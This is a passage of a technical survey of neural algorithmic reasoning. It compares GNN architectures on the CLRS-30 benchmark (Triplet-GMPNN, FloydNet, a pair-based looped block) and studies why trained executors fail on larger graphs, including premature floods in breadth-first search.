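CLRS-30 omits the knapsack problem, for which no known algorithm is fast on every input. If the weight limit, or capacity, is a small whole number, though, dynamic programming solves the problem by filling in a table. The entry for the first i items and capacity c is the best total value possible:

$$V_{i,c}=\max\big(V_{i-1,c},\;V_{i-1,\,c-w_i}+v_i\big)$$

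Item i has weight $w_i$ and value $v_i$, and can be taken only if it fits. Suppose the first item weighs 2 and is worth 3, and the second weighs 3 and is worth 4. In the second row, at capacity 5, the algorithm compares 3, the value without the second item, with 3 + 4 = 7, the value of taking it and using the remaining capacity of 2 for the first. A second table records each decision, and reading it backwards from the last item gives the chosen set.

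Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *KNARsack*, trained one network to fill in the tables row by row, with the true rows as hints, and another to read the decisions backwards. A single network for both jobs was too unstable to train. Three choices mattered for larger inputs:

- The first network has one node per capacity, and each edge carries a label for how far apart its two capacities are. An item of weight 3 needs the entry three places back, and the label lets the network find it.
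- The processor has no constant terms or normalisation, so multiplying every item's value by ten multiplies the table by ten. With values ten times larger than in training, an ordinary processor's score at the training size fell from 99% to 46%, while this one stayed at 99%.
- The second network doesn't see the items' values. When it did, it looked for a shortcut from the values to the answer instead of reading the table, and it did worse on larger problems.

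The training problems had up to 16 items and a capacity of up to 16. The table shows how often each method chose exactly the right set.

| Items | Capacity | Network that picks items directly | Learned table, learned reading | Learned table, exact reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 38.5% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 16 | 64 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 57.8% |
| 32 | 32 | 0% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 64 | 16 | 3.1% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
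| 64 | 64 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Supervising the table clearly helps when only one dimension grows, or when both double. When both quadruple, no method gets a single set exactly right. Reading the learned table exactly also fails at that size, so the errors must already be in the table.

### Why not just run the algorithm?

A learned executor can at best match the algorithm it imitates on that algorithm's own task, as the essay in The Gradient concedes. The position paper *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, March 2026) calls for every paper in the field to explain, with evidence, why an existing solver is not enough.

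They define a neural algorithmic reasoning system as a pipeline of neural networks that learns to carry out an algorithm through its own internal computation, without calling an external algorithm when it runs. Its design or training must favour the algorithm, for example through a matching architecture, hints or a sequence of lessons that teaches basic operations first. The definition excludes the parallel Bellman-Ford solvers of Ong, Huszár and Veličković, because their procedure is fixed, and generic networks trained on an algorithmic task without any such bias.

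He and colleagues list several situations in which the approach is the wrong tool:

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| The task is well defined and a classical method solves it efficiently | The classical method |
| The stakes are high and the answer needs a certificate that it is optimal or feasible | The classical method |
| The learned version would be slower, harder to debug or less stable on unfamiliar data | The classical method |
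| Only the mapping from input to output matters, not a reusable procedure | A standard network |
| The only aim is to train a network through an algorithm | A method that obtains gradients from the existing solver |

That leaves problems with noisy or incomplete inputs, goals that people can show by example but not write down, and repeated problems of one narrow kind, such as daily deliveries in a single region. The Gradient's essay gives an example from representation theory, a branch of algebra. An algorithm existed for the quantity mathematicians wanted, but it needed information they didn't have. A GNN modelled on that algorithm could learn from the data they had, and it gave the best results.

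Knapsack with known weights and values doesn't meet these criteria, so KNARsack is useful as a study of learning but not as a solver. Route planning from raw traffic data meets the noise criterion, but a network that predicts edge lengths for an exact solver can handle noise too. He and his colleagues therefore propose directly comparing a learned shortest-path executor with a built-in solver on the Warcraft maps. Ong's 2023 experiments were already close to that comparison, and a set of exact solvers running in parallel clearly did best on the larger maps.

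## One architecture for many algorithms: what specialised structure costs

Structure that suits one algorithm can hinder another. Researchers can measure this effect by running a single architecture on all thirty CLRS-30 tasks and comparing the scores.

### Tasks that do not fit message passing

Bellman-Ford suits a GNN because every node can update at once from its neighbours, and later steps correct any distance that is still too long. Depth-first search leaves much less room for error, because its result depends on the order in which it visits nodes. In the four-node graph, a search that starts at A and takes neighbours in alphabetical order visits A, B, C and D in that order. C is a neighbour of A, but its parent is B, because the search reaches C from B.

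Suppose that a chain of fifty nodes joins B to C in place of the single edge. Depth-first search follows the whole chain before it returns to A, so C's parent is the last node in the chain. If any edge in the chain is missing, C's parent is A. One distant edge can therefore change the answer at C, while in breadth-first search C's parent is always A.

Other tasks cause different problems. Insertion sort moves one number at a time, but a GNN layer updates every node at every step and has to learn to keep most of them unchanged. String matching needs a running count of matching characters, which the network has to carry along the text.

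The first networks that researchers tried on CLRS-30 had opposite strengths. According to Ibarz and colleagues, a GNN with a maximum aggregator averaged 63% on graph tasks and 12% on sorting, while a memory network averaged 24% and 72%. Neither reached 4% on string matching.

### Triplet-GMPNN

In 2022, Ibarz and colleagues built a network meant to cope with all thirty tasks. Besides the training changes described earlier, Triplet-GMPNN adds four pieces of structure:

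- Every node sends messages to every other node, whether or not the input graph has an edge between them, in case the given edges are a poor guide.
- A gate mixes each node's new vector with its old one. It starts almost closed, so a node keeps roughly 95% of its old vector until training changes this.
- Each pair of nodes gets its own vector, which the network computes by taking a maximum over all possible third nodes. These are the triple messages that Dudzik and Veličković proposed for Floyd-Warshall.
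- For sorting only, the output layer forces the answer towards a valid ordering, in which no two numbers have the same predecessor.

The average over the thirty tasks was 80.04%. (The 74.14% in the original paper is an average over eight task categories, which gives small categories as much weight as large ones.) Results still varied widely, with 97% on Bellman-Ford, 49% on Floyd-Warshall, 20% on the Knuth-Morris-Pratt string-matching algorithm and 0.5% on quickselect, which finds the median of a list.

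The group then trained a single processor on all thirty tasks, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. On average, this shared network matched the thirty specialised ones. The gate had clearly raised the specialised networks' average, but it made the shared network worse, so they removed it. They also cut the execution traces into 16-step pieces for training, which helped the shared network considerably overall and lowered performance only on Bellman-Ford. Huang and colleagues still used Triplet-GMPNN as their main processor in 2026.

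### FloydNet

Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, make pairs of nodes the main object of the computation. The network keeps a vector $R_{ik}$ for every ordered pair of nodes and updates it through every possible third node j, called a pivot. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, one layer computes

$$R_{ik}\leftarrow R_{ik}+\sum_j \alpha_{ijk}\,\big(V_1R_{ij}+V_2R_{jk}\big),\qquad \alpha_{ijk}\propto\exp\big\langle QR_{ik},\;K_1R_{ij}+K_2R_{jk}\big\rangle$$

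where Q, K₁, K₂, V₁ and V₂ are trained matrices and the weights α add up to 1 over all pivots. For A and C in the four-node graph, the pivot B offers a candidate made from the vectors for A–B and B–C. Floyd-Warshall would add the lengths 2 and 3, compare the sum with the direct length of 7 and keep 5. FloydNet has to learn both how to combine the two vectors and how much weight each pivot deserves. It also tries all pivots at once, whereas Floyd-Warshall takes them in a fixed order.

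The designers therefore build in a state for every pair of nodes, the rule that two relations combine through a shared node, and identical treatment of all nodes. They don't build in addition, the minimum or the order of steps. Each layer can join two routes that the previous layer found, so six layers are in principle enough for routes of 64 edges.

The running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. One layer considers about 262,000 combinations of three nodes at 64 nodes, 4.1 million at 160 and a billion at 1,000. An ordinary GNN on a 1,000-node graph with five neighbours per node sends 5,000 messages per layer. Yu and colleagues wrote an optimised version that avoids storing all the combinations. At 256 nodes, their original code took 61.5 times as long as the optimised version and used 31.6 times as much memory. The running time is still cubic, which they accept rules out direct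 use on graphs with millions of nodes. The network is also large, with 73 million weights in a 32-layer version.

Hints had mixed effects. They raised FloydNet's score on depth-first search from 75.10% to 100% and helped on five other tasks, four of them dynamic programming problems. They lowered binary search from 94% to 25% and Floyd-Warshall from 96% to 64%, and on nine tasks the version with hints ran out of memory. The comparison is somewhat biased against hints, because they used so much memory that those networks were limited to 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 without them. Sorting is awkward for a GNN because the traces go one step at a time, but the task itself doesn't require that order, and without hints FloydNet scored 100% on all four sorting algorithms.

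The same architecture works outside CLRS-30. Yu and colleagues trained it on graphs of up to 100 nodes with random edge lengths to find the shortest tour through all the nodes. With ten attempts per graph, it found an optimal tour on 99.8% of graphs with 101 to 200 nodes, compared with 38.8% for Linkern, a standard non-learned method. Training used 64 graphics processors, and producing the solved examples with an exact solver took over a million processor-core hours.

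### A block with learned tests

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, also keeps a vector for every ordered pair and updates it through a third item, but the block is much smaller and repeats with the same weights. Its main version, the general block, has 146,552 weights. For the pair A and D in the four-node graph, one loop works as follows:

1. Each of 128 channels has two learned yes-or-no tests. One looks at the pair formed by A and a middle item, and the other at the pair formed by that item and D.
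2. Half of the channels count the middle items that pass both tests. One channel might look for nodes with edges to both A and D, and find only C. Another might look for nodes with an edge to A but none to D, and find only B.
3. These channels work in twos and pass on only whether the first count is larger and whether the counts are equal. Here both counts are 1, so the answers are no and yes.
4. The other half of the channels find the middle item that passes their tests most strongly, and pass on its strength as a number between 0 and 1.
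5. The block adds the results to the vector for A and D, and the next loop begins.

Training uses only final answers, with no hints, and 4 to 8 loops at a time. At test time the block runs for 8 loops. The block's designer supplies the state for pairs, the third item, the counting and comparing, and the repetition. Each task also has its own input layer and an output layer suited to the kind of answer. For Floyd-Warshall, for example, the output layer selects a middle node for each pair. On five tasks with weighted edges, the input includes each length relative to the typical shortest edge in that graph, passed through three fixed formulas. The configuration is otherwise the same on all thirty tasks.

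### The scores

The table gives scores on the official test inputs, which have 64 elements, after training on inputs of up to 16. The general block's scores are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Triplet-GMPNN | FloydNet, no hints | FloydNet, as published | General block, one per task | General block, one for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
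| Floyd-Warshall | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Depth-first search | 100% | 75.1% | 100% | 73.0% | 79.6% |
| Heapsort | 49.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quickselect | 0.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 19.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Optimal search tree | 73.8% | 74.5% | 82.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| Task scheduling | 87.3% | 91.5% | 91.1% | 89.0% | 99.1% |
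| **Average of all thirty** | **80.04%** | **94.81%** | **96.64%** | **97.04%** | **97.20%** |

Ten of FloydNet's thirty published scores come from runs with hints. Mohsenvand also took the best score on each task from the other published models, including a FloydNet trained on less data. Those best scores average 92.69%, higher than any one of these models averages across the tasks.

The general block leads the published FloydNet by only 0.4 points, and that lead depends on a few tasks. The block wins on 10 tasks, ties on 7 and loses on 13. Without quickselect, FloydNet would lead by about a quarter of a point, and without depth-first search, the general block's lead would grow to 1.3 points. Mohsenvand scored several earlier designs on the official test inputs before settling on this one, so its results there may be slightly inflated. On newly generated inputs, the shared block averaged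 97.06%.

The shared block reached an average of 97.20% after two changes. Mohsenvand divided the deadlines in task scheduling by the number of tasks, which raised the score on that task from 92% to 99%, and ran depth-first search for as many loops as there are nodes. With 8 loops on every task, the average is 96.92%.

A high score at 64 nodes doesn't prove that the block can carry out a long computation, because the answers in the official Bellman-Ford test are only 4 to 7 edges deep. On a map of 250 nodes with routes of up to 63 edges, three trained copies of the general block found 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 predecessors after 71 loops.

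Some of the remaining errors come from training rather than the architecture. The optimal search tree task asks for the arrangement of sorted items that takes the fewest steps to search on average, and a short dynamic programming rule solves it. The block gave exact answers when Mohsenvand built this rule into it, but gradient descent did not find the rule. A plain search through 219,672 small candidate programs found it in three seconds from 200 training inputs, although Mohsenvand had chosen the set of candidates knowing the answer.

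### Depth-first search

Depth-first search is the general block's worst task, at 72.97%. Triplet-GMPNN gets 100% because its hints give the search in order and it runs one step for each step of the algorithm. The general block has no hints and runs only 8 loops for 64 nodes. But hints do not solve the problem on larger graphs. At 160 nodes, FloydNet found 60.6% of the parents without hints and only 26.4% with them.

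With shortest paths, each loop can double the length of the routes covered. Mohsenvand proves that depth-first search has no such shortcut for this kind of block, unless every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time also has an extremely fast parallel solution, which most computer scientists doubt. If they are right, a block whose number of loops grows only like a fixed power of log n must give wrong parents on some graphs. In practice, Mohsenvand uses one loop per node.

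More loops alone did not solve the problem. Three copies of the general block, trained with 8 to 32 loops and tested with 64, scored 97%, 76% and 88%. The vectors pass from loop to loop as real numbers, and small errors in them build up. Deeper in the search, the gap between the true parent's score and its closest rival's shrinks, and sometimes the rival scores higher.

Mohsenvand then changed the block so that it rebuilds its state at every loop from yes-or-no results. All three copies were right on every 64-node graph, but they still made mistakes at 128 nodes, because the nodes' positions in the search order entered the block as ordinary numbers. A final version, which only compares positions with each other, was right on every graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

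### Extra help for particular tasks

That final version belongs to what Mohsenvand calls the cold setting, in which the block never mixes the input's numbers into its vectors. It stores them exactly, compares them and keeps only the results of the comparisons. This suits twelve tasks whose answers depend only on which numbers are larger, such as sorting. The cold block made no errors in any run on nine of them. Several tasks also received task-specific help.

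| Tasks | Extra help | General block | With the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | Comparisons of positions, more training loops, one loop per node at test time | 73.0% | 100% |
| Strong components | The same | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| Task scheduling | Deadlines relative to the number of tasks, fixed positions | 89.0% | 99.9% |
| Quickselect | Eight extra training sizes, and training on answers from the second loop onwards | 99.8% | 100% |
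| Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra and a related task | A built-in rule that adds lengths and keeps the smallest sum | 99.6% to 99.8% | 100% |
| Floyd-Warshall | The same rule, and which middle node gave the smallest sum | 99.7% | 100% |
| Kruskal | The same rule, with the larger of two lengths in place of their sum | 99.5% | 100% |
| Prim | Kruskal's rule, and a count of edges along the tree | 98.9% | 99.98% |

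With all this help, the average over the thirty tasks is 98.44%. Mohsenvand treats that figure as a ceiling because the route-length rule comes from the designer, not training. Without the rule, and with only the benchmark's standard inputs, the average is 97.98%, which still depends on choices Mohsenvand made after seeing results. With every choice as first planned, the average is 94.77%, mostly because the first cold version of quickselect scored 16%.

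Cold structure can also hurt performance on tasks that need arithmetic. To decide whether two line segments cross, a network has to multiply coordinates. The general block gets 99.33% on this task, but the cold block can only compare numbers, and it stayed near chance at 44.30% even when Mohsenvand supplied the product. A shared block with one general half and one cold half did better on strong components and Prim's algorithm but worse on tasks that compute with numbers. It averaged 96.40%, against 96.87% for a purely general block under the same test conditions.

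### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build their own knowledge into a system because this helps over the length of a typical project. Over a longer period, computation gets much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering structure, not ideas about the world such as space, objects or symmetries.

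The CLRS-30 results partly fit this account. The general block does not use the special output layer for sorting, and both it and FloydNet do well on most tasks without hints. FloydNet also improved with more data. When Yu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's fixed training set with an unlimited supply of new examples and kept the other settings the same, its average score rose from 90.13% to 96.64%, and its score on Knuth-Morris-Pratt rose from 27% to 99%. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses a language model to revise the architecture over many rounds, with CLRS as a test.

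However, both networks keep much of their structure. FloydNet even has a built-in symmetry, so renumbering a graph's nodes cannot change its answers. Mohsenvand tested the importance of the pair vectors by replacing them with one vector per item, in a version with all the extra help. The average across all thirty tasks fell from 98.44% to 76.76%. Twelve tasks, including sorting, searching and single-source shortest paths, lost at most half a percentage point. The average for the other eighteen, which include depth-first search, spanning trees and most of the dynamic programming tasks, fell from 97.40% to 61.31%. These results come from a single run, but the overall drop is far larger than the gaps between FloydNet and the general block.

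Keeping a state for pairs also limits what the network can compute. Mohsenvand uses known results in logic to prove one such limit, for lists of equations that each state whether the sum of three unknown bits is odd or even. If the items carry no position labels, no network of this shape can always tell whether such a list has a solution, whatever its weights or number of loops.

A test of a much more general system supports Sutton's side. Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the same kind of problems as text, with two worked examples each and no tools. There were eight tasks, including depth-first search, with eight inputs per task at each size. The model answered all 64 questions correctly at 16 elements and 63 of 64 at 64 elements, but it wrote between 3,759 and 23,575 tokens (short pieces of text) for each of the larger graph problems. The general block needs 90 milliseconds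 per answer on a laptop. On these problems, built-in structure now helps more by saving computation than by improving accuracy.

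## How trained executors fail on larger inputs

Trained executors fail on larger graphs for several reasons. The growing number of neighbours per node is the one researchers have studied longest. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, point out that in most CLRS-30 graph tasks, every pair of nodes has a 50% chance of being connected. A node therefore averages 7.5 neighbours in a 16-node training graph and 31.5 in a 64-node test graph.

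### Neighbourhoods that change with size

Yehudai and colleagues proved that unfamiliar neighbourhoods allow bad solutions, and they also measured the effect. They labelled random graphs with the outputs of a GNN with fixed random weights, then trained a second GNN to match the labels, so a solution that worked for every size was guaranteed to exist. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each possible edge had a 30% chance of being included. The error was practically zero on new graphs of that size but grew steadily as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. The network did much better on larger graphs when the researchers lowered the chance of an edge to keep the number of neighbours per node the same. On 100-node graphs, the error was lowest at a 15% chance, which gives about as many neighbours as in training.

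The networks in that experiment had at most three layers, but an algorithm usually needs more steps on a larger graph. Mahdavi and colleagues separated the two changes by using graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. They trained networks without hints on 100,000 graphs with four neighbours per node. In one test the graphs grew from 16 to 32 nodes. In another they stayed at 32 nodes but had eight neighbours per node. The table shows how many individual predictions were right and, in brackets, how many graphs were entirely right.

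| Algorithm | Twice as many nodes | Twice as many neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% (97.8%) | 100% (100%) |
| Depth-first search | 81.8% (3.7%) | 98.9% (81.6%) |
| Prim | 95.3% (53.2%) | 85.7% (4.5%) |
| Floyd-Warshall | 64.5% (0%) | 52.0% (0%) |

Performance on depth-first search fell mainly because of the extra nodes, and on Prim's algorithm mainly because of the extra neighbours. Breadth-first search seemed unaffected by either, but these graphs are shallow, so the search ends after a few steps.

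The position values that a network receives also change with graph size. CLRS-30 gives node i of n the position (i − 1)/n, so neighbouring positions differ by 1/16 in a 16-node graph and by 1/64 in a 64-node graph. A network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs failed when Mahdavi and colleagues gave it graphs of the same size with the positions of the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. Training half of the time on random positions in increasing order raised the score on one dynamic programming task from 81% to 92%, but raised the depth-first search score only from 25% to 32%.

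### Graphs of up to 1,600 nodes

Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *SALSA-CLRS*, built a benchmark for much larger graphs. It covers six graph algorithms and sends messages only along a graph's own edges, whereas CLRS-30 connects every pair of nodes. The training graphs are random and have at most 16 nodes. The test graphs have up to 1,600 nodes and come in three kinds:

- Random graphs, in which the chance of an edge falls with size, so the number of neighbours grows only slowly.
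- Watts-Strogatz graphs, which start as a ring of nodes joined to their nearest neighbours and have a few edges moved at random.
- Delaunay graphs, which join points in a plane into triangles and have fewer than six neighbours per node on average.

For breadth-first search, one of the benchmark's networks, PGN, found this share of the predecessors when trained without hints:

| Nodes | Random | Watts-Strogatz | Delaunay |
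|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 160 | 99.5% | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| 1,600 | 98.9% | 80.6% | 40.3% |

Depth probably explains much of the difference. At 800 nodes, the farthest node is about 4 edges from the source in a random graph and about 17 in a Delaunay graph.

The benchmark's three networks also made errors on most random graphs with 800 nodes, despite their high scores. They found 98% to 99% of predecessors but got at most 4.6% of the graphs entirely right. Even 99% accuracy leaves an average of eight wrong nodes in a graph of that size.

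### Nodes marked as reached too early

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used the SALSA-CLRS training distribution to study breadth-first search step by step. In this algorithm, a node is reached if any of its neighbours was reached one step earlier. Their network passes each node the average and the maximum of its neighbours' reached marks, so one step of the network can express this rule directly. The network also keeps a hidden vector at each node, which a gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates by mixing old and new information. Another input is the node's number of neighbours, divided by eight, which breadth-first search does not need.

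The benchmark has no graphs that are both deep and dense, so the researchers built some. Each is a chain of 16-node groups. All nodes within a group are connected to each other, and two random edges join each group to the next. A chain of 64 groups has 1,024 nodes with about 15 neighbours each, and on average the farthest node is 77 edges from the source.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained the network 23 times with different random starting weights and data orderings. All 23 runs were perfect on mazes up to 403 edges deep. On the chains of 32 and 64 groups, 17 were perfect and six marked nodes as reached before the search could have arrived, which they call a premature flood. These six runs marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early and none too late. In one of them, the marks were correct until step 16, when the network marked the first nodes too early, and by step 17 it had marked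 the whole graph.

Training could not have revealed this failure. The six networks reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs, but 99% of those graphs are at most five edges deep. After step five, the search has only 156 of their 61,200 nodes left to reach.

To locate the fault, the researchers reset the hidden vectors to zero every four steps while the trained networks ran, but kept the reached marks. Five of the six networks then got every node right. The sixth began to flood within five steps, too early for the resets to help. The error therefore builds up in the hidden vectors, which the algorithm does not need, since the next step depends only on the reached marks.

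### The number of neighbours as the trigger

The same six networks were exact on chains with groups of four or eight nodes, which are about as deep but less dense. The chains with 16-node groups differ in the input that represents each node's number of neighbours. In training, this input averaged 0.62, and only one node had the maximum of 1.88. In the chains with 16-node groups, every node has a value of 1.88 or above.

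Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi confirmed the cause by overwriting this input. When they set it to 1.6 at every node, the run described above flooded after 48 steps. At 1.9 it flooded after 16 steps, and at 3.0 after two. An input of 1.9 also made all six networks flood on a maze where they had been perfect. Fixing the input at 1.0 removed every flood.

Density causes errors on shallow graphs too. On the 800-node random graphs, the 23 networks found 58.1% of the predecessors on average, while a rule that always picks the lowest-numbered neighbour finds about 23%. Fixing the input at 1.0 or training new networks without it raised the score to 100%, and both changes gave perfect results on all 21 sets of test graphs.

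The hidden vector might cause a flood in two ways. It might count steps, so that the network marks everything once the count is high enough and the input is unusual. Or it might drift towards "reached" while the input is unusual and stay put otherwise. The researchers separated these by giving the network a typical input for the first k steps and the true input afterwards. If the vector counts, the typical steps add to the count. If it drifts, they only delay the flood. For the run that normally floods at step 16, the predictions and results were:

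| Steps with a typical input | Flood if the vector counts | Flood if it drifts | Observed flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| 32 | 33 | 48 | 40 |

A rule fixed in advance classified three of the six networks as drifting, none as counting, and three as between the two predictions. Starting a new run from hidden vectors taken from the typical steps gave the same classification. In all six networks, the hidden vectors moved much faster under an unusual input than under a typical one.

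### Cutting the gradient between steps

Training normally adjusts the weights by tracing each error back through all earlier steps. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained the same 23 networks without passing errors back between steps, so each step learned only from its own error. None of these networks flooded on the deep dense chains. When errors could pass back through just one earlier step, seven networks failed.

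This evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between six failures and none has a p-value of 0.03, or 0.16 after correction for the study's eight main comparisons. The researchers examined three of the networks with cut gradients further, and these also flooded, but only when the neighbour input reached 2.2 or more. On the 800-node random graphs, cutting the gradient raised the score only to 77.1%, while removing the input raised it to 100%. Cutting the gradient seems to make the network less sensitive to the unneeded input without making that input harmless.

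### Sums and other updates

The choice of aggregator can cause similar failures even when the network has no input for the number of neighbours. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed that input and replaced the network's two averages with sums, 15 of 23 networks failed on the deep chains under ordinary training and 10 of 23 with the gradient cut. With averages, none failed under either method. Some of the failing networks flooded and others stalled, marking nodes late or never.

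A node in the dense chains sums the hidden vectors of 15 to 18 neighbours, against a median of five in training. Scaling that sum down to five neighbours' worth made 15 of the 25 failing networks exact, so the size of the sum explains much of the problem but not all of it. The choice of update matters too. A version that replaces the GRU by adding the message to the old hidden vector and rescaling the result failed in all 23 runs under both training methods, and in some runs even without the neighbour input. The researchers could not explain those failures.

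More neighbours per node do not always cause errors. Wittig and colleagues trained shortest-path networks on a few short paths, and the error was no higher on graphs of 1,024 nodes than on graphs of 64. It was also no higher when the average number of neighbours grew with graph size than when it stayed fixed. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's network could express breadth-first search in a single step, but adding one superfluous input, or using a sum instead of an average, was enough to make it fail on larger graphs. Either change allowed training to fit the small graphs in another way.

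### Floods that start at a fixed step

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then trained SALSA-CLRS's own three networks, GIN, PGN and RecGNN, with the benchmark's code and hints. These networks use a maximum aggregator and no neighbour input, so the researchers expected at most one run of each to flood. Among the runs that fitted 16-node graphs, three of seven GIN runs, one of ten PGN runs and none of eight RecGNN runs flooded on the deep chains.

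The number of neighbours did not trigger these floods. One GIN run flooded at step 18 on both chains and mazes, another near step 39, and the PGN run near step 28. Each run's nearly constant starting step suggests that the hidden vector counts steps, but the study did not examine these networks' hidden vectors. Replacing GIN's maximum with a sum was much worse, as all seven fitted runs marked nodes early, starting at step one or two.

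### Which test graphs can show these failures

The benchmark's test sets differ greatly in what they can detect:

| Test graphs | What they can show |
|---|---|
| Random, up to 1,600 nodes | Harm from unusual numbers of neighbours, mostly from 800 nodes. The search ends after about five steps, before a late flood can start. |
| Watts-Strogatz, up to 1,600 nodes | Little about late floods, because the search lasts 13 steps or fewer on average. |
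| Delaunay, up to 800 nodes | Neither kind of flood. All 23 GRU networks were perfect here, including the six that flood on dense chains. |
| Delaunay, 1,600 nodes | Floods at a fixed step. The GIN run that floods at step 18 did so on 199 of 200 graphs. |

A late flood has even less chance to appear in CLRS-30, where the test graphs for breadth-first search have 64 nodes. The choice of score matters too, because on mazes, always picking the lowest-numbered neighbour finds more than half of the predecessors by accident. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore also report the distance from the source up to which at least 95% of nodes turn positive at exactly the right step.

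Test graphs can also be too easy in other ways. In one CLRS-30 task, a network must find a graph's bridges, the edges whose removal disconnects part of the graph. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a network that scored 98% on this task. They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each graph made of two random clusters. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the clusters and was therefore a bridge, while the other graph had a second joining edge, so neither was a bridge. The network was right about both graphs in seven pairs (0.7%), while random guessing would be right in 25%. The benchmark's bridges mostly lie on chains that hang off a larger cluster, so a network can find them without checking whether another route exists.

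### Wider training data and range checks

Adding suitable graphs to the training set is an effective remedy. With 200 dense chains of eight groups added to the 6,000 training graphs, all 23 of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's GRU networks were perfect on all 21 test sets. Adding chains of four groups also removed the floods, even though none of these chains was deeper than the deepest original training graph. By contrast, after 2,000 sparse grids up to 26 edges deep were added, one network still flooded and the score on 800-node random graphs fell from 58% to 44%.

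This remedy requires knowing which kind of graph is missing from training. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend checking whether each input and aggregated value has the same range on the large graphs as in training. That check would have caught the problems with the neighbour input and the sums, but not the floods at a fixed step, which appear only on deep graphs. Five of 23 networks still flooded with a published remedy for overthinking, the loss of accuracy when a network runs for more steps than it was trained for.

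If some larger graphs are available, a network can learn from them. In Yehudai and colleagues' synthetic tasks, even one labelled large graph helped significantly. They also had networks predict what each node's neighbourhood contains, in unlabelled small and large graphs, before learning the main task. This raised average accuracy on large graphs across seven real datasets from 63.5% to 67.5%, compared with 70.0% on small graphs.

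Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, freeze the processor and use labelled graphs of intermediate size to train a small extra network that adjusts the hidden vectors between steps. This trains far fewer weights than retraining the whole network. According to their analysis, the method succeeds only if the possible improvement exceeds the error from estimating it on few graphs plus any benefit that disappears at larger sizes.

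### Training the network to ignore irrelevant parts

A different approach uses the fact that many inputs lead to the same next step. In the four-node graph, depth-first search moves from A to B, so B's parent is A. Adding a node E with an edge to B does not change this, because E comes later in the alphabet. Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, turned this observation into Hint-ReLIC, the method that beat training without hints on most graph algorithms. It replaces the usual loss on the hints with a comparison between an input and an enlarged copy. For B's parent, the main term is

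$$-\log\frac{\exp \phi(f_{BA},f'_{BA})}{\sum_{u\neq A}\exp\phi(f_{BA},f'_{Bu})}$$

Here $f_{BA}$ is the network's vector for "A is B's parent" in the original graph, $f'$ marks the vectors in the enlarged graph, and φ measures similarity. Training pushes the vectors for the right parent to be similar in both graphs and different from those for wrong parents, such as E. Another loss term pushes the predicted probabilities to be the same in both graphs. Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that if the vectors support this finer comparison equally well whatever the irrelevant part of the graph contains, then the hint predictions do not depend on that part. The theorem doesn't show that training meets this condition.

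On 64-element inputs, the method raised the score on heapsort from 32% to 95% and on strong components from 39% to 77%, while Prim's algorithm stayed at about 88%. Part of the gain comes from a separate change, an extra hint that reverses each pointer, which alone raised heapsort to 49%. The enlarged copies have at most one node more than the largest training input, so the method teaches a network to ignore irrelevant elements without showing it large graphs. The researchers had to design the additions by hand for each algorithm.

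A network can also learn to ignore too much. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, tested this on minimum spanning trees. In the four-node graph, the tree consists of A–B, B–C and C–D. If a new node E is joined to D by an edge of length 2, all three edges stay in the tree. If E is also joined to A by an edge of length 1, the new edges close a loop through all five nodes, and the longest edge in the loop, B–C, drops out of the tree.

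Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer, a network that uses attention between the parts of a graph, on 16-node graphs. They then took 64-node graphs that it solved perfectly and attached another 64 nodes to each by a single edge. This addition cannot change the correct answer for the original graph, but the network's prediction for that part changed in 53% to 66% of cases.

They next trained the network to ignore such attachments, using three methods, and tested it on 16-node graphs with 16-node attachments. The share of graphs with a wrongly changed prediction fell from 2.9% to between 0.5% and 2.0%, and accuracy on ordinary graphs hardly changed. But when an attachment joined by two edges did change the correct answer, the network changed its prediction for the affected edge in only 66% to 79% of cases, down from 97.6%. Its response rate to a changed length inside the original graph stayed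 near 99.5%, so a test using only that change would have missed the decline.

One remedy for spanning trees is to split the graph into blocks that each stay connected when any one node is removed, then run the network on each block separately. This works because whether an edge belongs to the tree depends only on its own block. With an ordinarily trained network, the method removed every wrongly changed prediction that Dong and Qin had observed, without lowering accuracy or the response to real changes. The designer has to know how the task splits up, so the method builds in another part of the algorithm's structure.

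## Forcing the network to keep discrete states

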